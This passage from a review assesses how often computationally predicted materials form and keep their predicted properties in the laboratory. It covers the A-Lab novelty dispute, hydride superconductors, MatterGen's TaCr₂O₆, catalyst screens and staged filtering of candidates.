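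2. Keeping only those below the OQMD hull leaves 14.
3. The last step removes targets for which every structure below the hull has unstable vibrations, meaning that a small push would make the atoms move into a different arrangement. The team calculated these vibrations with MatterSim. This leaves 11.

All eight compounds that formed are among the 11, so the success rate rises from 24% to 73%, or from 9% to 27% by the strict test. Most of the improvement comes from excluding targets likely to be disordered. None of the 14 targets with a disorder probability above 0.5 formed, and nine of them gave a disordered version of the predicted structure instead.

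These figures probably overstate how well the filter works, because the team chose the criteria after seeing which of the same 34 samples had worked. ZrPt₅Si, one of the three new compounds, has a value that rounds to 0.20, just below the cutoff of 0.2. Even if the team had fixed the criteria in advance, 8 successes in 11 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 94%.

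The most successful earlier trial gives the filter some independent support, since 10 of the 15 compounds made in it have a disorder probability below 0.2. But the filter would have rejected the other five, which were also made successfully. A fair test would apply the criteria to a fresh list and then try to make both the accepted and the rejected compounds.

### Earlier trials

*Prediction and accelerated laboratory discovery of previously unknown 18-electron ABX compounds* (Gautier, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) describes the most successful trial, which was limited to compounds with three elements in equal parts and 18 outer electrons per formula unit. Chemists had already made 83 of the 483 possible combinations. For each of the other 400, the team compared about 40 possible structure types, checked the vibrations and calculated the energies of competing phases. They predicted that 54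 would be stable.

The team tried to make 16 of these by arc melting and heating in sealed tubes, and 15 formed in the predicted structure. Electron microscopy confirmed the structures and compositions, and the measured cell dimensions were typically within 1 to 2% of the predicted ones. The team also tried to make nine compounds it had predicted to be unstable, and none formed. Few studies include this kind of control, although most arbitrary combinations of elements would fail anyway.

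The 16 compounds the team tried to make were not a random sample of the 54 predicted to be stable, because the team avoided toxic elements and many compounds with a small predicted margin of stability. Fifteen of the 16 formed, but only six as pure samples. The other nine came out mixed with other phases, and the predicted structures helped the team recognize them. The team also failed to make InNiBi, which is not counted among the 16 because it was not on their list of stable compounds.

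*Computational and experimental investigation for new transition metal selenides and sulfides* (Narayan, Rubeck and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar search. The team chose 27 sets of three elements with no known three-element compound and identified 24 candidates. They tried to make 15 of them, and none formed. Most of the reactions produced only compounds of two elements. The team heated powders in sealed tubes, passed a reactive gas over them at 900 °C, followed some reactions with X-rays as the temperature rose, and grew thin films of one system.

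Narayan and colleagues had expected a low rate. They kept every candidate up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, so as not to miss real compounds. They assumed that the calculated energies of real compounds scatter around the hull with a standard deviation of 0.1 eV, so the cutoff would keep 84% of them. In similar systems with known compounds, about 2 real compounds compete with roughly 15 proposed structures below the cutoff. The chance that any one candidate is real is then about

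0.84 × 2/15 ≈ 0.11.

With less favourable assumptions, the chance of success per candidate falls to about 5%. At 5 to 10% per candidate, 15 attempts would all fail between 21 and 46% of the time, so the result fits the estimate. A stricter cutoff at the hull would raise the chance to only 20% (0.5 × 2/5) and would miss half of the real compounds.

Predicted oxides were not much easier to make. In *How the AI-assisted discovery and synthesis of a ternary oxide highlights capability*, Montoya, Grimley and colleagues (2024) used a program that proposes crystals, checks them with DFT and learns from the results. It explored 192 systems of two metals and oxygen. The team tried to make two predicted compositions in each of six systems. They found two new phases, both in the calcium–ruthenium–oxygen system, and neither had a predicted structure. The one they isolated was a distorted version of the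 known compound CaRuO₃ with extra calcium.

Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, screened 4.4 million calculated structures with a model trained on which compounds chemists had already made. They tried to make 24 oxides in three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed, and 7 of the remaining 16 contained the target. Six of these seven targets had been reported before. The seventh appears to be a form of Y₂MnFeO₆, but it made up only 3.3% of its sample, and two known forms made up the rest. Di Gianluca and colleagues would not have counted it as a success, because they required the target to be the largest phase. In an earlier trial with a model that considered only chemical formulas, Prein and colleagues made none of nine targets.

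### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley where robots mix powders, heat them and measure their X-ray patterns. Software then identifies the product and changes the recipe if the target has not formed. In 2023, its team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 after some human help. The targets lay on or near the Materials Project's hull, and the team cross-checked them against data from Google DeepMind.

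Doubts surfaced within days, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Leeman and colleagues then reanalysed all 43 products and concluded that none was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known compounds with site disorder, which the software had mistaken for the predicted ordered versions. Most of the others were known compounds or mixtures that the software had misidentified. The software had identified a few products correctly, but other researchers had already reported those compounds. Two other groups reached similar conclusions.

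The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A-Lab's team chose targets that the Materials Project marks as theoretical. But that database contains no disordered compounds, so an ordered version of a known disordered material looks new. Leeman and colleagues argue that if a predicted compound differs from a known one only in being ordered, researchers must prove that it is ordered. The material made by Microsoft's MatterGen team raised the same issue, since chemists had made a disordered form of it in 1971.

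In 2026, A-Lab's team published a correction that lowered its count of successes to 36 of 57 targets. The team explained that "new" had meant new to the platform that made the predictions, and that it counted partially disordered versions of a target as successes.

Both sides can be right about what they measured. The corrected 63% is how often the robots made something with the target's composition and basic structure, which is a useful result for an automated laboratory. It does not show that the simulations predicted new compounds, and Leeman and colleagues make the stronger case on that question.

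### Why the rates differ

The table compares the trials by each team's own count and by the strict test.

| Trial | Compounds analysed | Successes by the team's count | New, in the predicted structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Montoya and colleagues | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 at most |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
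| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The definition of success alone can change the rate several-fold. Di Gianluca and colleagues had a 9% success rate by a strict test that did not count disordered versions. If they had counted them, as A-Lab's team did, their rate would have been 53% (18 of 34), not far from A-Lab's 63%.

Chemistry probably explains much of the contrast between 15 of 16 and 0 of 15. Definitions don't explain it, because both teams looked for new, ordered compounds. Before making anything, Gautier and colleagues tested their method on 44 known compounds, and it correctly identified all of them as stable in the observed structure. In the family that Narayan and colleagues searched, only 40% of 106 known three-element compounds lay on the calculated hull. This family contains many magnetic compounds of iron, manganese and similar metals, for which common functionals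 are less reliable. A check against known compounds takes no laboratory work and would have shown that the predictions for this family were weak.

The predicted margin below the hull also matters. The six pure compounds that Gautier and colleagues made lay at least 130 meV per atom below their hull, about five times the median margin for the eight that formed in the 2026 trial. If DFT errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 88 meV, a compound 130 meV below the hull has a 93% chance of being truly stable, and one 25 meV below has a 61% chance.

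However, a large margin does not guarantee that a compound will form. LaFeSe₂ was the most stable candidate that Narayan and colleagues found, at 176 meV per atom below the hull, but it did not form. They concluded that errors in the functional alone could explain their failed syntheses.

A simulation can also wrongly predict that a crystal is stable if the comparison leaves out a competing phase. Gautier and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing each candidate with both known phases and hypothetical ones modelled on related compounds.

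Temperature favours disorder, and most syntheses are hot. Sc₃Pd₂Cu shows how large the effect can be. In the sample, scandium mostly kept to its own half of the positions, while palladium and copper mixed at random on the other half in a ratio of two to one. Ideal mixing of this kind lowers the free energy by

½ × kT × [⅔ ln(3/2) + ⅓ ln 3] ≈ 35 meV per atom at 1000 °C.

The ordered version would have to be at least that much lower in energy than the random one to be stable at this temperature. It might become stable as the sample cools, but by then the atoms may move too slowly to rearrange. Di Gianluca and colleagues could not tell whether this happened or the predicted order is never stable.

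The synthesis method limits which compounds can form. Sulfur and selenium evaporate so readily that Narayan and colleagues could heat their sealed tubes to only about 700 °C. Some oxides predicted by Montoya and colleagues needed silver or ruthenium in unusually high oxidation states, and many of these would have been stable only at oxygen pressures several orders of magnitude higher. The team did make known three-element oxides in four of the six systems, so the heat was enough to drive reactions there, which makes it less likely that the failures were simply due to unreacted powders.

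Even a perfect energy calculation would not show how fast each possible phase forms (its kinetics). Montoya and colleagues give titanium dioxide as an example. DFT predicts that its most stable form has a monoclinic structure, but the compound commonly exists in three other forms. A compound that fails to form by one synthesis route may therefore still form by another.

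## Which simulated properties hold up when they are measured?

A crystal that forms as predicted may still lack the property it was designed for. Predictions made before measurement have held up best for hydrogen-rich superconductors under very high pressure. Theorists predicted a transition temperature of 296 K for one lanthanum–scandium hydride, and experimenters later measured up to 298 K. Predictions have held up worst for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into fuels, where calculated binding energies explained almost none of the differences between new compositions.

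### Stiffness

The bulk modulus K measures how strongly a material resists being squeezed from all sides. If K is 200 GPa, a pressure of 2 GPa (about 20,000 atmospheres) shrinks the volume by about 1%. K depends on how steeply the energy rises as the crystal shrinks, so DFT can calculate it for any small crystal.

Microsoft's MatterGen team trained its generator on the calculated bulk moduli of 5,000 crystals and then generated 8,192 crystals for each of four targets, from 50 to 200 GPa. The team kept only oxides, which are easier to make, and removed crystals that were unstable or already in its reference database. This left 75 of the 32,768, and experts picked four to make. One, TaCr₂O₆, formed. The attempt to make Mn₃NiO₆ produced a known oxide of the same metals, and two molybdenum compounds gave no diffraction lines. Chemists had already made one of these, Cr₂MoO₆, under high pressure,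 but the reference database lacked it.

The target for TaCr₂O₆ was 200 GPa, and DFT gave 222 GPa for the generated structure. The team's best measurement was 169 GPa, and the average of four was 158. Part of this "measured" value comes from a simulation. The team pressed a diamond tip into the sample, which gives Young's modulus Y, the resistance to stretching or squeezing along one direction. It then used the formula

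K = Y / [3(1 − 2ν)],

where ν, Poisson's ratio, describes how much a material narrows when stretched. The team took ν = 0.30 from DFT. With the highest Y, 202 GPa, this gives 169 GPa, but a ν of 0.25 would give 135 and a ν of 0.35 would give 225. A modest error in ν could therefore account for the whole gap between prediction and measurement.

The PBE functional is unlikely to have caused the discrepancy, because it usually makes crystals too soft and so should have put the calculated value below the measured one. The team suspects that its pellet was not fully dense.

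The sample also differed from the prediction in that tantalum and chromium shared positions at random, whereas the generator had placed them in separate positions. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, traces this disordered oxide to a 1971 report of Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ and shows that the compound was in MatterGen's reference data. Ordered versions of it were in the training data too. The novelty check missed the match because the generated crystal had a different composition and its metals were ordered.

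Juelsholt also refitted the team's X-ray data. The original fit had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which distorts the estimated amount of each metal. With realistic vibrations, the composition came out as Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ instead of Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂, with about 10% chromium oxide impurity instead of 2%. Juelsholt cautions that the new composition may also be somewhat off, because the team did not fully describe its instrument.

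Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ has a measured bulk modulus of 181 GPa. A mixture with a similar composition would probably have a similar value even if it had not been designed to reach 200 GPa, so rough agreement with that target is weak evidence for the design method.

An older search tested calculated stiffness more directly. Chemists used machine learning to screen 118,287 compounds from crystal databases, then made a rhenium–tungsten carbide and a molybdenum–tungsten borocarbide. They measured the bulk modulus of both by squeezing tiny samples between the two diamonds of a diamond anvil cell. The measured values were within 10% of the predictions.

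### Calculating a transition temperature

A superconductor carries current without resistance below its transition temperature, T_c. In a conventional superconductor, an electron slightly distorts the lattice of atoms, and the distortion attracts a second electron, so the two form a pair. A calculation of T_c follows the same chain:

1. DFT finds the relaxed structure and its electrons.
2. Further calculations give the frequencies at which the atoms vibrate.
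3. The program computes how strongly each vibration affects the electrons. The result is a curve called the Eliashberg spectral function, α²F(ω), where ω is the frequency.
4. Two summaries of this curve, the coupling strength λ and an average frequency ω_log, give T_c.

A common formula for the last step, due to Philip Allen and Robert Dynes, is

T_c = (ω_log / 1.2) exp[ −1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ)) ],

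with ω_log expressed as a temperature. The number μ* represents the repulsion between electrons. Researchers usually choose it, often at about 0.1, instead of calculating it.

For a metal with λ = 1 and ω_log = 200 K, the formula gives a T_c of 14 K. Hydrogen atoms are light and vibrate quickly, so a hydride might have an ω_log of 1,200 K, which raises T_c to 84 K. If λ is also 2, T_c reaches 173 K. The choice of μ* matters most when the coupling is weak or moderate. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.21 cuts the first metal's T_c from 14 K to 7 K.

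The theory works well for conventional superconductors because atoms move much more slowly than electrons, so theorists can leave out the most complicated interactions between the two. The electrons in most of these metals are also spread out, which suits common density functionals. *Superconducting hydrides under pressure* (Pickard, Errea and Eremets, 2019) describes conventional superconductivity as well understood and its transition temperatures as accurately predictable.

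### Hydrides under pressure

The first major success was predicting the superconducting transition temperature, T_c, of H₃S, which forms when hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, partly breaks down under pressure. According to the review *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (2019), Duan and coworkers independently predicted the compound's structure and a T_c of 191 to 204 K at 200 GPa shortly before the measurement appeared. *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures* (Drozdov, 2015) reports the measured value of 203 K. It also explains that H₂S was chosen for the experiment partly because theorists had predicted a T_c of about 80 K for that compound near 100 GPa.

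Theorists predicted that in lanthanum hydride, LaH₁₀, each lanthanum atom would sit inside a cage of 32 hydrogen atoms, and that T_c would be about 280 K near 200 GPa. *Superconductivity at 250 K in lanthanum hydride under high pressures* (Drozdov, Kong et al., 2018) reports a test of this prediction. The team heated lanthanum and hydrogen in a diamond anvil cell and measured a T_c of 250 K near 170 GPa. The lanthanum atoms had the predicted arrangement, and the crystal's volume implied 9.6 hydrogen atoms per lanthanum, close to the predicted 10.

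They also tested the mechanism by replacing hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy and vibrates more slowly. If vibrations pair the electrons, T_c should fall by a factor of about √2, from 250 to 177 K. The highest T_c they measured in a deuteride was 168 K. The comparison assumes that both samples had the same structure, which the team had not yet confirmed.

The predictions were weaker on which phases form and at what pressure. *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) points out that LaH₁₀ formed at 170 GPa, where an early calculation had found its structure unstable. The calculated stability of hydrides depends heavily on how the program treats hydrogen's large, irregular vibrations. Drozdov and colleagues also measured a T_c of 215 K in a second phase that they tentatively identify as LaH₁₁, for which theorists had predicted a very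 low T_c.

The closest match is for LaSc₂H₂₄. Some of the researchers who later made it had predicted a T_c of 296 K at 250 GPa. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports samples that became superconducting at 271 to 298 K, at pressures between 195 and 266 GPa. The longer edge of the repeating cell measured 4.86 Å, compared with a predicted 4.83 Å.

Here too, the property was easier to predict than the synthesis. LaSc₂H₂₄ was stable from 167 GPa upward on the calculated convex hull, so the team first tried to make it below 200 GPa. Three runs gave a T_c of only about 250 K, which is typical of LaH₁₀. About ten more attempts between 200 and 250 GPa did no better, and the compound formed only near 260 GPa.

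The evidence for the structure and the superconductivity has gaps. X-rays locate the metal atoms but barely detect hydrogen, so the team estimated the hydrogen content (24.3 atoms per formula unit at 254 GPa) from the crystal's volume. The samples were 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small to check whether they expelled a magnetic field, a standard test of superconductivity. Instead, the team showed that the resistance fell to zero in two samples and that a 9-tesla field lowered T_c by about 11 K.

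Some predictions for hydrides have failed. Silane, SiH₄, had a predicted T_c of about 100 K but a measured one of 17 K, according to *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019). Theorists predicted a T_c of 305 to 326 K for YH₁₀, but experimenters trying to make it had obtained only YH₆ and YH₉ by the time of the review *Tuning Chemical Precompression* (2021). The successful predictions also come from a selected group of hydrides. Drozdov and colleagues noted in 2018 that theorists had already studied nearly all hydrides of a single element, and experimenters naturally tried the most promising ones first.

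### A screen for superconductors at ordinary pressure

Gibson, Hire and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery*, searched for conventional superconductors that work at ambient pressure. Calculating the spectral function α²F(ω) is the slow step, so they trained neural networks on about 7,000 DFT results to predict it. On materials held out of training, the most accurate version predicted T_c with an average error of 0.87 K relative to DFT.

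Gibson and colleagues started with about 86,000 metals from databases and 1.22 million new structures, made by swapping elements in known metals for their neighbours in the periodic table. Fast models reduced the new structures to 5,600 without DFT. The learned potential used in this step, M3GNet, underestimated energies above the hull by about 140 meV per atom, and DFT then cut the 5,600 to 1,300. After further checks, they ran the full calculation on 866 materials. DFT gave a T_c above 5 K for 741 of these, including 69 with a T_c of at least 20 K.

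Researchers made two of the screen's 741 candidates, both variants of the known superconductor Be₂Nb₃ with hafnium replacing some of the niobium. A more careful calculation first lowered the predicted T_c values, partly because it used a μ* of 0.21, the value that reproduces the T_c of Be₂Nb₃. Both compounds superconduct, but only at temperatures below the screen's 5 K threshold.

| Compound | Predicted T_c | Measured T_c |
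|---|---|---|
| H₃S | 191–204 K at 200 GPa | 203 K |
| LaH₁₀ | about 280 K near 200 GPa | 250 K near 170 GPa |
| LaSc₂H₂₄ | 296 K at 250 GPa | 271–298 K at 195–266 GPa |
| SiH₄ | about 100 K | 17 K at 120 GPa |
| YH₁₀ | 305–326 K at 250 GPa | not made by 2021 |
| Be₂HfNb₂ | 7.5 K, later 5.1 K | 4.24 K |
| Be₂Hf₂Nb | 14.9 K, later 9.3 K | 3.18 K |

Site disorder explains much of the difference between the calculated and measured T_c of Be₂Hf₂Nb. In the calculated crystal, hafnium and niobium have separate positions, but X-ray data showed them sharing one. The electrical resistance also barely fell as the sample cooled, which is typical of a disordered metal. When Gibson and colleagues calculated T_c for several disordered arrangements, the lowest value was 4.2 K, much closer to the measured 3.18 K.

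In LaSc₂H₂₄, by contrast, the atoms' sizes favour an ordered structure. Song and colleagues estimate that lanthanum is 17% larger than scandium at 254 GPa, too large a difference for the two to swap places easily. Lanthanum and cerium differ by only about 3%, and their mixed hydrides are disordered.

### Why the theory does not work for cuprates

Cuprates are copper oxides whose T_c reaches 133 K at ordinary pressure, far above that of any known conventional superconductor at that pressure. Their copper d electrons repel one another strongly, and common functionals are least accurate for such electrons. Most physicists also think that magnetic fluctuations among the electrons, rather than vibrations, cause the pairing. If so, the electrons produce the attraction that binds them, and theorists cannot treat its source as much slower than the electrons, as they do with vibrations. No formula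 like Allen–Dynes reliably predicts a cuprate's T_c from its structure.

*Generating is not discovering* (Inácio, 2026), a preprint from a Brazilian company, describes a program that estimates whether magnetic fluctuations could pair a material's electrons and, if so, in what pattern. The program found the expected pattern for two cuprates and an iron arsenide. It found no magnetic pairing in niobium, Nb₃Sn and MgB₂, where lattice vibrations pair the electrons instead. All six materials were already known, and Inácio corrected two of the calculations along the way.

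The program does not predict T_c. It normally sets the repulsion between electrons to a fixed fraction of the value at which each material would become magnetic, which hides real differences between materials. Inácio tested this with SrRu₂As₂, which resembles the iron arsenide but does not superconduct above 1.8 K. The ruthenium compound scored slightly higher than the iron one with the usual setting (0.110 against 0.096), but almost zero when both had the same absolute repulsion. Inácio had decided before running the tests that both had to succeed, and acknowledges choosing the second one afterwards.

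Inácio also applied this approach to 1,248 crystals generated by MatterGen. None was new, stable and had a structure suited to magnetic pairing.

### Catalysts

A catalyst's performance depends on its surface, which is a tiny part of the material and changes with its surroundings. The usual calculation places a molecule or fragment on a clean, perfect surface and computes the adsorption energy, which is the energy change when it sticks. A good catalyst binds the reacting fragments strongly enough that they react but weakly enough that the products can leave. A graph of activity against adsorption energy therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and chemists call it a volcano plot.

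Abed, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Open Catalyst Experiments 2024 (OCx24)*, compared simulations of catalysts with experiments. They made 572 samples of metal alloys and tested 441 electrodes, including repeats, under industrial conditions. For the simulations, they calculated how six fragments bind to 19,406 materials. They ran 685 million relaxations with learned potentials and checked the resulting energies with DFT.

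The study fitted a formula linking the adsorption energies to measured performance, rather than using the energies as direct predictions, and then tested it on combinations of elements left out of the fit. Fitting removes any error that is the same for every material, such as that of a functional that always binds hydrogen too strongly by the same amount. It also makes the test easier than predicting performance from physics alone.

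In the hydrogen evolution reaction, an electrode splits water and releases hydrogen gas. The energies of two fragments, H and OH, explained 59% of the variation in measured voltage between compositions (R² = 0.59), but simple properties of the elements, such as atomic radius and electronegativity, explained 53%.

The adsorption energies had a clearer advantage on materials outside the tested set. The formula based on them ranked platinum, the best-known catalyst for the reaction, near the top, although no sample contained it. The formula based on elemental facts rated about half of all the materials above platinum. The adsorption-energy ranking is still imprecise, because 3,869 materials, a fifth of the total, scored better than platinum or too close to it to distinguish. That formula is also linear, so it cannot produce a peak by itself. The volcano shape in the published graph must come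 from how the binding energies of H and OH vary together across materials.

The same approach largely failed for carbon dioxide reduction. The table gives R² for the best general model, which used adsorption energies and facts about the elements.

| Product | Similar compositions in the fit | New combinations of elements |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.44 | 0 |
| Liquids (estimated) | 0.43 | 0.18 |
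| Ethylene | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen evolution takes two electrons per molecule and has one product. Making one molecule of ethylene from carbon dioxide takes twelve electrons, and many steps can lead to other products instead. Small errors in the calculated energies of competing steps can therefore change the predicted main product.

The calculations also leave out much of what happens at a working electrode. Abed and colleagues list the electrolyte, its acidity, the temperature and the reactor design as omissions. Water molecules and the electric field at the surface can stabilize some fragments more than others. Chemists often account for voltage by shifting the energy of each step by one eV per electron for every volt, but this leaves out the field's effect on the molecules. The surface may also dissolve, oxidize or rearrange during the reaction.

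The samples often differed from the calculated crystals too. After merging similar samples, Abed and colleagues had 179 materials to compare, and X-ray tests matched only 43 of them to a specific calculated crystal. Even for a known crystal, the surfaces a nanoparticle will expose are hard to predict. For hydrogen evolution, a plain average over all surfaces gave an R² of 0.59, and weighting the surfaces by the particle shape that theory predicts lowered it to 0.41.

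Abed and colleagues expect predictions to improve with 10,000 or more tested samples. Other work adds missing physics to the simulations, such as Open Catalyst 2025, a set of nearly 8 million DFT calculations on surfaces in contact with solvent molecules and ions, which Meta and its partners released in 2025. Models trained on it can include the liquid, but the dataset contains no laboratory measurements. The 2024 study also had only predictions for the 436 materials without precious metals that it rated close to platinum or better.

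### Drug-like molecules

Drug researchers have tested binding free energy calculations on compounds that had not yet been made. *Discovery of Highly Potent Noncovalent Inhibitors of SARS-CoV‑2 Main Protease* describes a search for molecules that block an enzyme the COVID-19 virus needs to reproduce. The team scored 7,330 compounds with FEP+, a program that runs these calculations, and made 85 of them.

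The rank correlation between predicted and measured binding for the 85 compounds was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect ordering. This is similar to FEP+'s results on compounds with known binding, so its accuracy did not drop much on new ones. Choosing compounds that were predicted to bind well probably made the test harder, since a narrower range of true values tends to lower the correlation.

A second campaign, described in *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization*, produced weaker binders for LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. It was one team's work for the public CACHE challenge, in which teams propose molecules for a protein and a laboratory then tests them.

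The paper starts from two weak binders that the team had found in an earlier round. The team calculated binding free energies for related molecules and chose 75, including 70 picked only for their top scores. The laboratory obtained and tested 35, and eight bound measurably, a hit rate of 23%.

The eight hits needed concentrations of 18 to 230 micromolar to occupy half of the protein, which is weak for a drug. Their binding free energies spanned only about 1.5 kcal/mol, roughly the spread that Liu and colleagues found between repeated runs of absolute binding free energy calculations. Calculations that noisy could help separate binders from non-binders but could hardly rank these eight.

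The 23% is also hard to interpret without a control group. All 75 choices depended on the calculation, and relatives of a known binder often bind too, so a chemist choosing by eye might have done as well. A good control would be similar molecules that the calculation rejected, made and tested in the same way.

The tuberculosis enzyme study, *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors*, comes closer to such a comparison, because the laboratory had also tested the compounds that the free energy calculation ranked poorly. All six active compounds ranked in the top 12 of 88, which would happen by chance about once in 590,000 random rankings. But the researchers ran the calculation after the tests, so it did not guide which compounds they tested.

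### Comparing the properties

In most of these results, agreement between simulation and measurement depends on whether the property follows from the simulated structure, the approximation suits the physics, and the sample resembles the model.

| Case | Property follows from the simulated structure | Approximation suits the physics | Sample resembles the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaH₁₀ and LaSc₂H₂₄, T_c | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as X-rays show | Close, or about 10% too high |
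| TaCr₂O₆, stiffness | Yes | Yes | Partly | Measured 24% below DFT |
| Be₂Hf₂Nb, T_c | Yes | Yes | No, disordered | Measured at a third of the prediction |
| Cuprates, T_c | Yes | No | Often disordered | No reliable prediction |
| Hydrogen evolution | Partly | Partly | For 43 of 179 materials | R² of 0.59 |
| Carbon dioxide reduction | No | No | For 43 of 179 materials | R² of 0 to 0.22 |
| Protease inhibitors, binding | Yes, with protein and water included | Mostly | Yes | Rank correlation of 0.75 |

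For crystals, the first condition usually means that the property comes from the bulk of the material. Drug binding depends on a small pocket and the water around it, but the simulation includes both. A drug molecule in the laboratory also has the same atoms in the same order as its model. Catalyst calculations usually leave out the liquid, and nobody knows exactly what the working surface looks like.

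Whether a simulated property holds up also depends on how the laboratory measures it. Resistance falls to zero as soon as one continuous path through the sample superconducts, so a hydride mixed with other phases can still show the predicted T_c. In the Be₂HfNb₂ sample, a small drop in resistance near 9 K came from traces of leftover niobium. A stiffness measurement instead averages over everything under the diamond tip, including pores and impurities. A catalyst test adds up the activity of many different surface sites, and a few unusual ones can dominate the total.

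## How can candidates be checked more reliably before they reach the laboratory?

Researchers usually check candidates in stages, running fast calculations on all of them and slower ones on those that pass. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 894 crystals that an earlier project had reported as stable and ends with 25 that it recommends making. How much chemists can trust such a list depends mostly on whether the stages make different mistakes.

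### What a second check adds

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, and that a filter correctly classifies 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. It passes 80 good candidates and 180 bad ones, so 31% of those that pass are good. A second filter that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently passes 64 of the 80 and 36 of the 180, which raises the share of good candidates to 64%.

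Each filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 and then to 16:9. The starting odds matter just as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were good, the same two filters would raise the share of good ones from 1% to only 14%.

If the second filter repeats all of the first one's mistakes, it passes the same 260 candidates. Most real checks repeat only some of those mistakes. Suppose the second filter passes half of the 180 bad candidates for the same wrong reason as the first, such as a competing phase that neither calculation included, and judges the rest independently. It then passes 108 bad candidates, compared with 36 for a fully independent filter, and only 37% of the candidates that pass both filters are good.

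Every filter also rejects some good candidates. Two independent filters lose 36 of the 100 good candidates, and a third would bring the loss to 49 while raising the share of good candidates among those that pass to 88%. A laboratory that can make only ten samples can accept that loss more easily than one looking for the single best material.

The order of the filters affects the amount of computing but not the result. If one filter takes 100 times as much computing as the other, running the fast one first takes about a quarter of the total.

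### From 894 crystals to 25

| Stage | Crystals left |
|---|---|
| Reported as stable | 894 |
| After removing rare-earth compounds, duplicates and known crystals | 603 |
| Within 1 meV per atom of a fuller PBE hull | 298 |
| Stable to small vibrations and to simulated heating | 166 |
| Within 1 meV per atom of a SCAN hull | 109 |
| Recommended for synthesis | 25 |

The cleaning removed 72 duplicates and 75 crystals that were already in the Materials Project. Chemists had made 59 of those 75. The other structures removed were rare-earth compounds and two structures with overlapping atoms.

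An and colleagues then compared the remaining crystals with a fuller set of competing phases, and half of them failed. For example, VBr₅ looks stable against VBr₂ and VBr₃, the two vanadium bromides on the Materials Project's hull. But the project that proposed VBr₅ had also calculated VBr₄ and a more stable form of VBr₃. With these included, VBr₅ lies 29 meV per atom above the hull and would break up into VBr₄ and bromine.

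Missing phases can only make a candidate look more stable than it is, because adding a phase never raises the hull. A search that keeps finding new phases has to recalculate the hulls for its earlier finds, as the vanadium bromides show.

The next stage ran two tests with MACE-MP-0, a learned potential. The first checked whether the crystal's vibrations were stable. The second simulated the crystal for a nanosecond at 1,000 K, or at 500 K if it melted, and checked whether its structure changed. Of the 298 crystals, 187 passed the vibration test and 252 passed the heating test, but 107 passed only one of the two.

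The heating test revealed changes that shorter simulations miss. The rhenium bromide ReBr₄ kept its structure for about 330 picoseconds and then rearranged into a lower-energy form. DFT simulations of this kind usually last only tens of picoseconds.

Requiring both tests probably discards some real materials. Thermal motion may stabilize some of the 86 crystals that passed only the heating test. Both tests can also be wrong in the same way, because they take their forces from the same potential. The heating test kept the size and shape of the simulated cell fixed, so it could not detect a transformation that changes either.

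Calculations with the SCAN functional then ruled out 57 of the 166 survivors. PBE places NiCl₃ on the hull, while SCAN places it 109 meV per atom above. SCAN is almost certainly right, since NiCl₂ is the only known stable nickel chloride, and the more highly charged nickel in NiCl₃ would tend to take electrons from chloride and release chlorine gas. SCAN also corrected the result for barium iodide, where PBE assigns a lower energy to a hypothetical structure than to the observed one.

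To choose the final 25, An and colleagues gave equal weight to how strongly each crystal resists decomposition and how many competing phases are known for its elements. They rescaled the combined score to run from 0 for the worst of the 109 crystals to 1 for the best, and kept those above 0.80. The score therefore ranks the crystals against one another and does not estimate the probability that any of them will form.

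None of the 25 candidates was made in the study, so their success rate is unknown. An and colleagues could have got some idea of it by running the 59 known compounds they removed at the start through the same stages, which would have shown how often each stage rejects a real material. No stage accounted for site disorder.

### Predicting site disorder

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained the neural network that Di Gianluca and colleagues used to estimate the chance of disorder in their 34-compound trial. It learned from 118,684 measured structures, 35% of them disordered.

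The network classified 90% of the structures in its test set correctly, while labelling every structure as ordered would have been correct for 65%. Its accuracy on new compounds is probably lower than 90%. Jakob and colleagues split the structures at random, and only 79,788 of the formulas were distinct, so the training data probably included some of the test formulas.

They then applied the network to the large databases. It flagged 39 to 47% of the Materials Project's formulas that are not in the experimental database, and 80 to 84% of GNoME's. GNoME's share may be high because many of its crystals contain four or more elements, which gives more chances for two to be similar. But many also have compositions unlike those in the training data, which makes the estimate uncertain.

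Jakob and colleagues also tested the network on cases that other researchers had examined. It flagged 16 of 23 A-Lab products with known disordered forms. It also flagged 9 of 10 GNoME crystals that chemists had judged to be artificially ordered, but this is weak evidence because the network flags 84% of all GNoME crystals and would typically flag eight or nine out of ten chosen at random.

The 34-compound trial is a better test because the syntheses came after the training. The team had chosen 26 of its targets without looking at the predicted disorder, and the published results give these counts:

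| Predicted probability of disorder | Targets | Ordered compound | Disordered mixture | Other phases or unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
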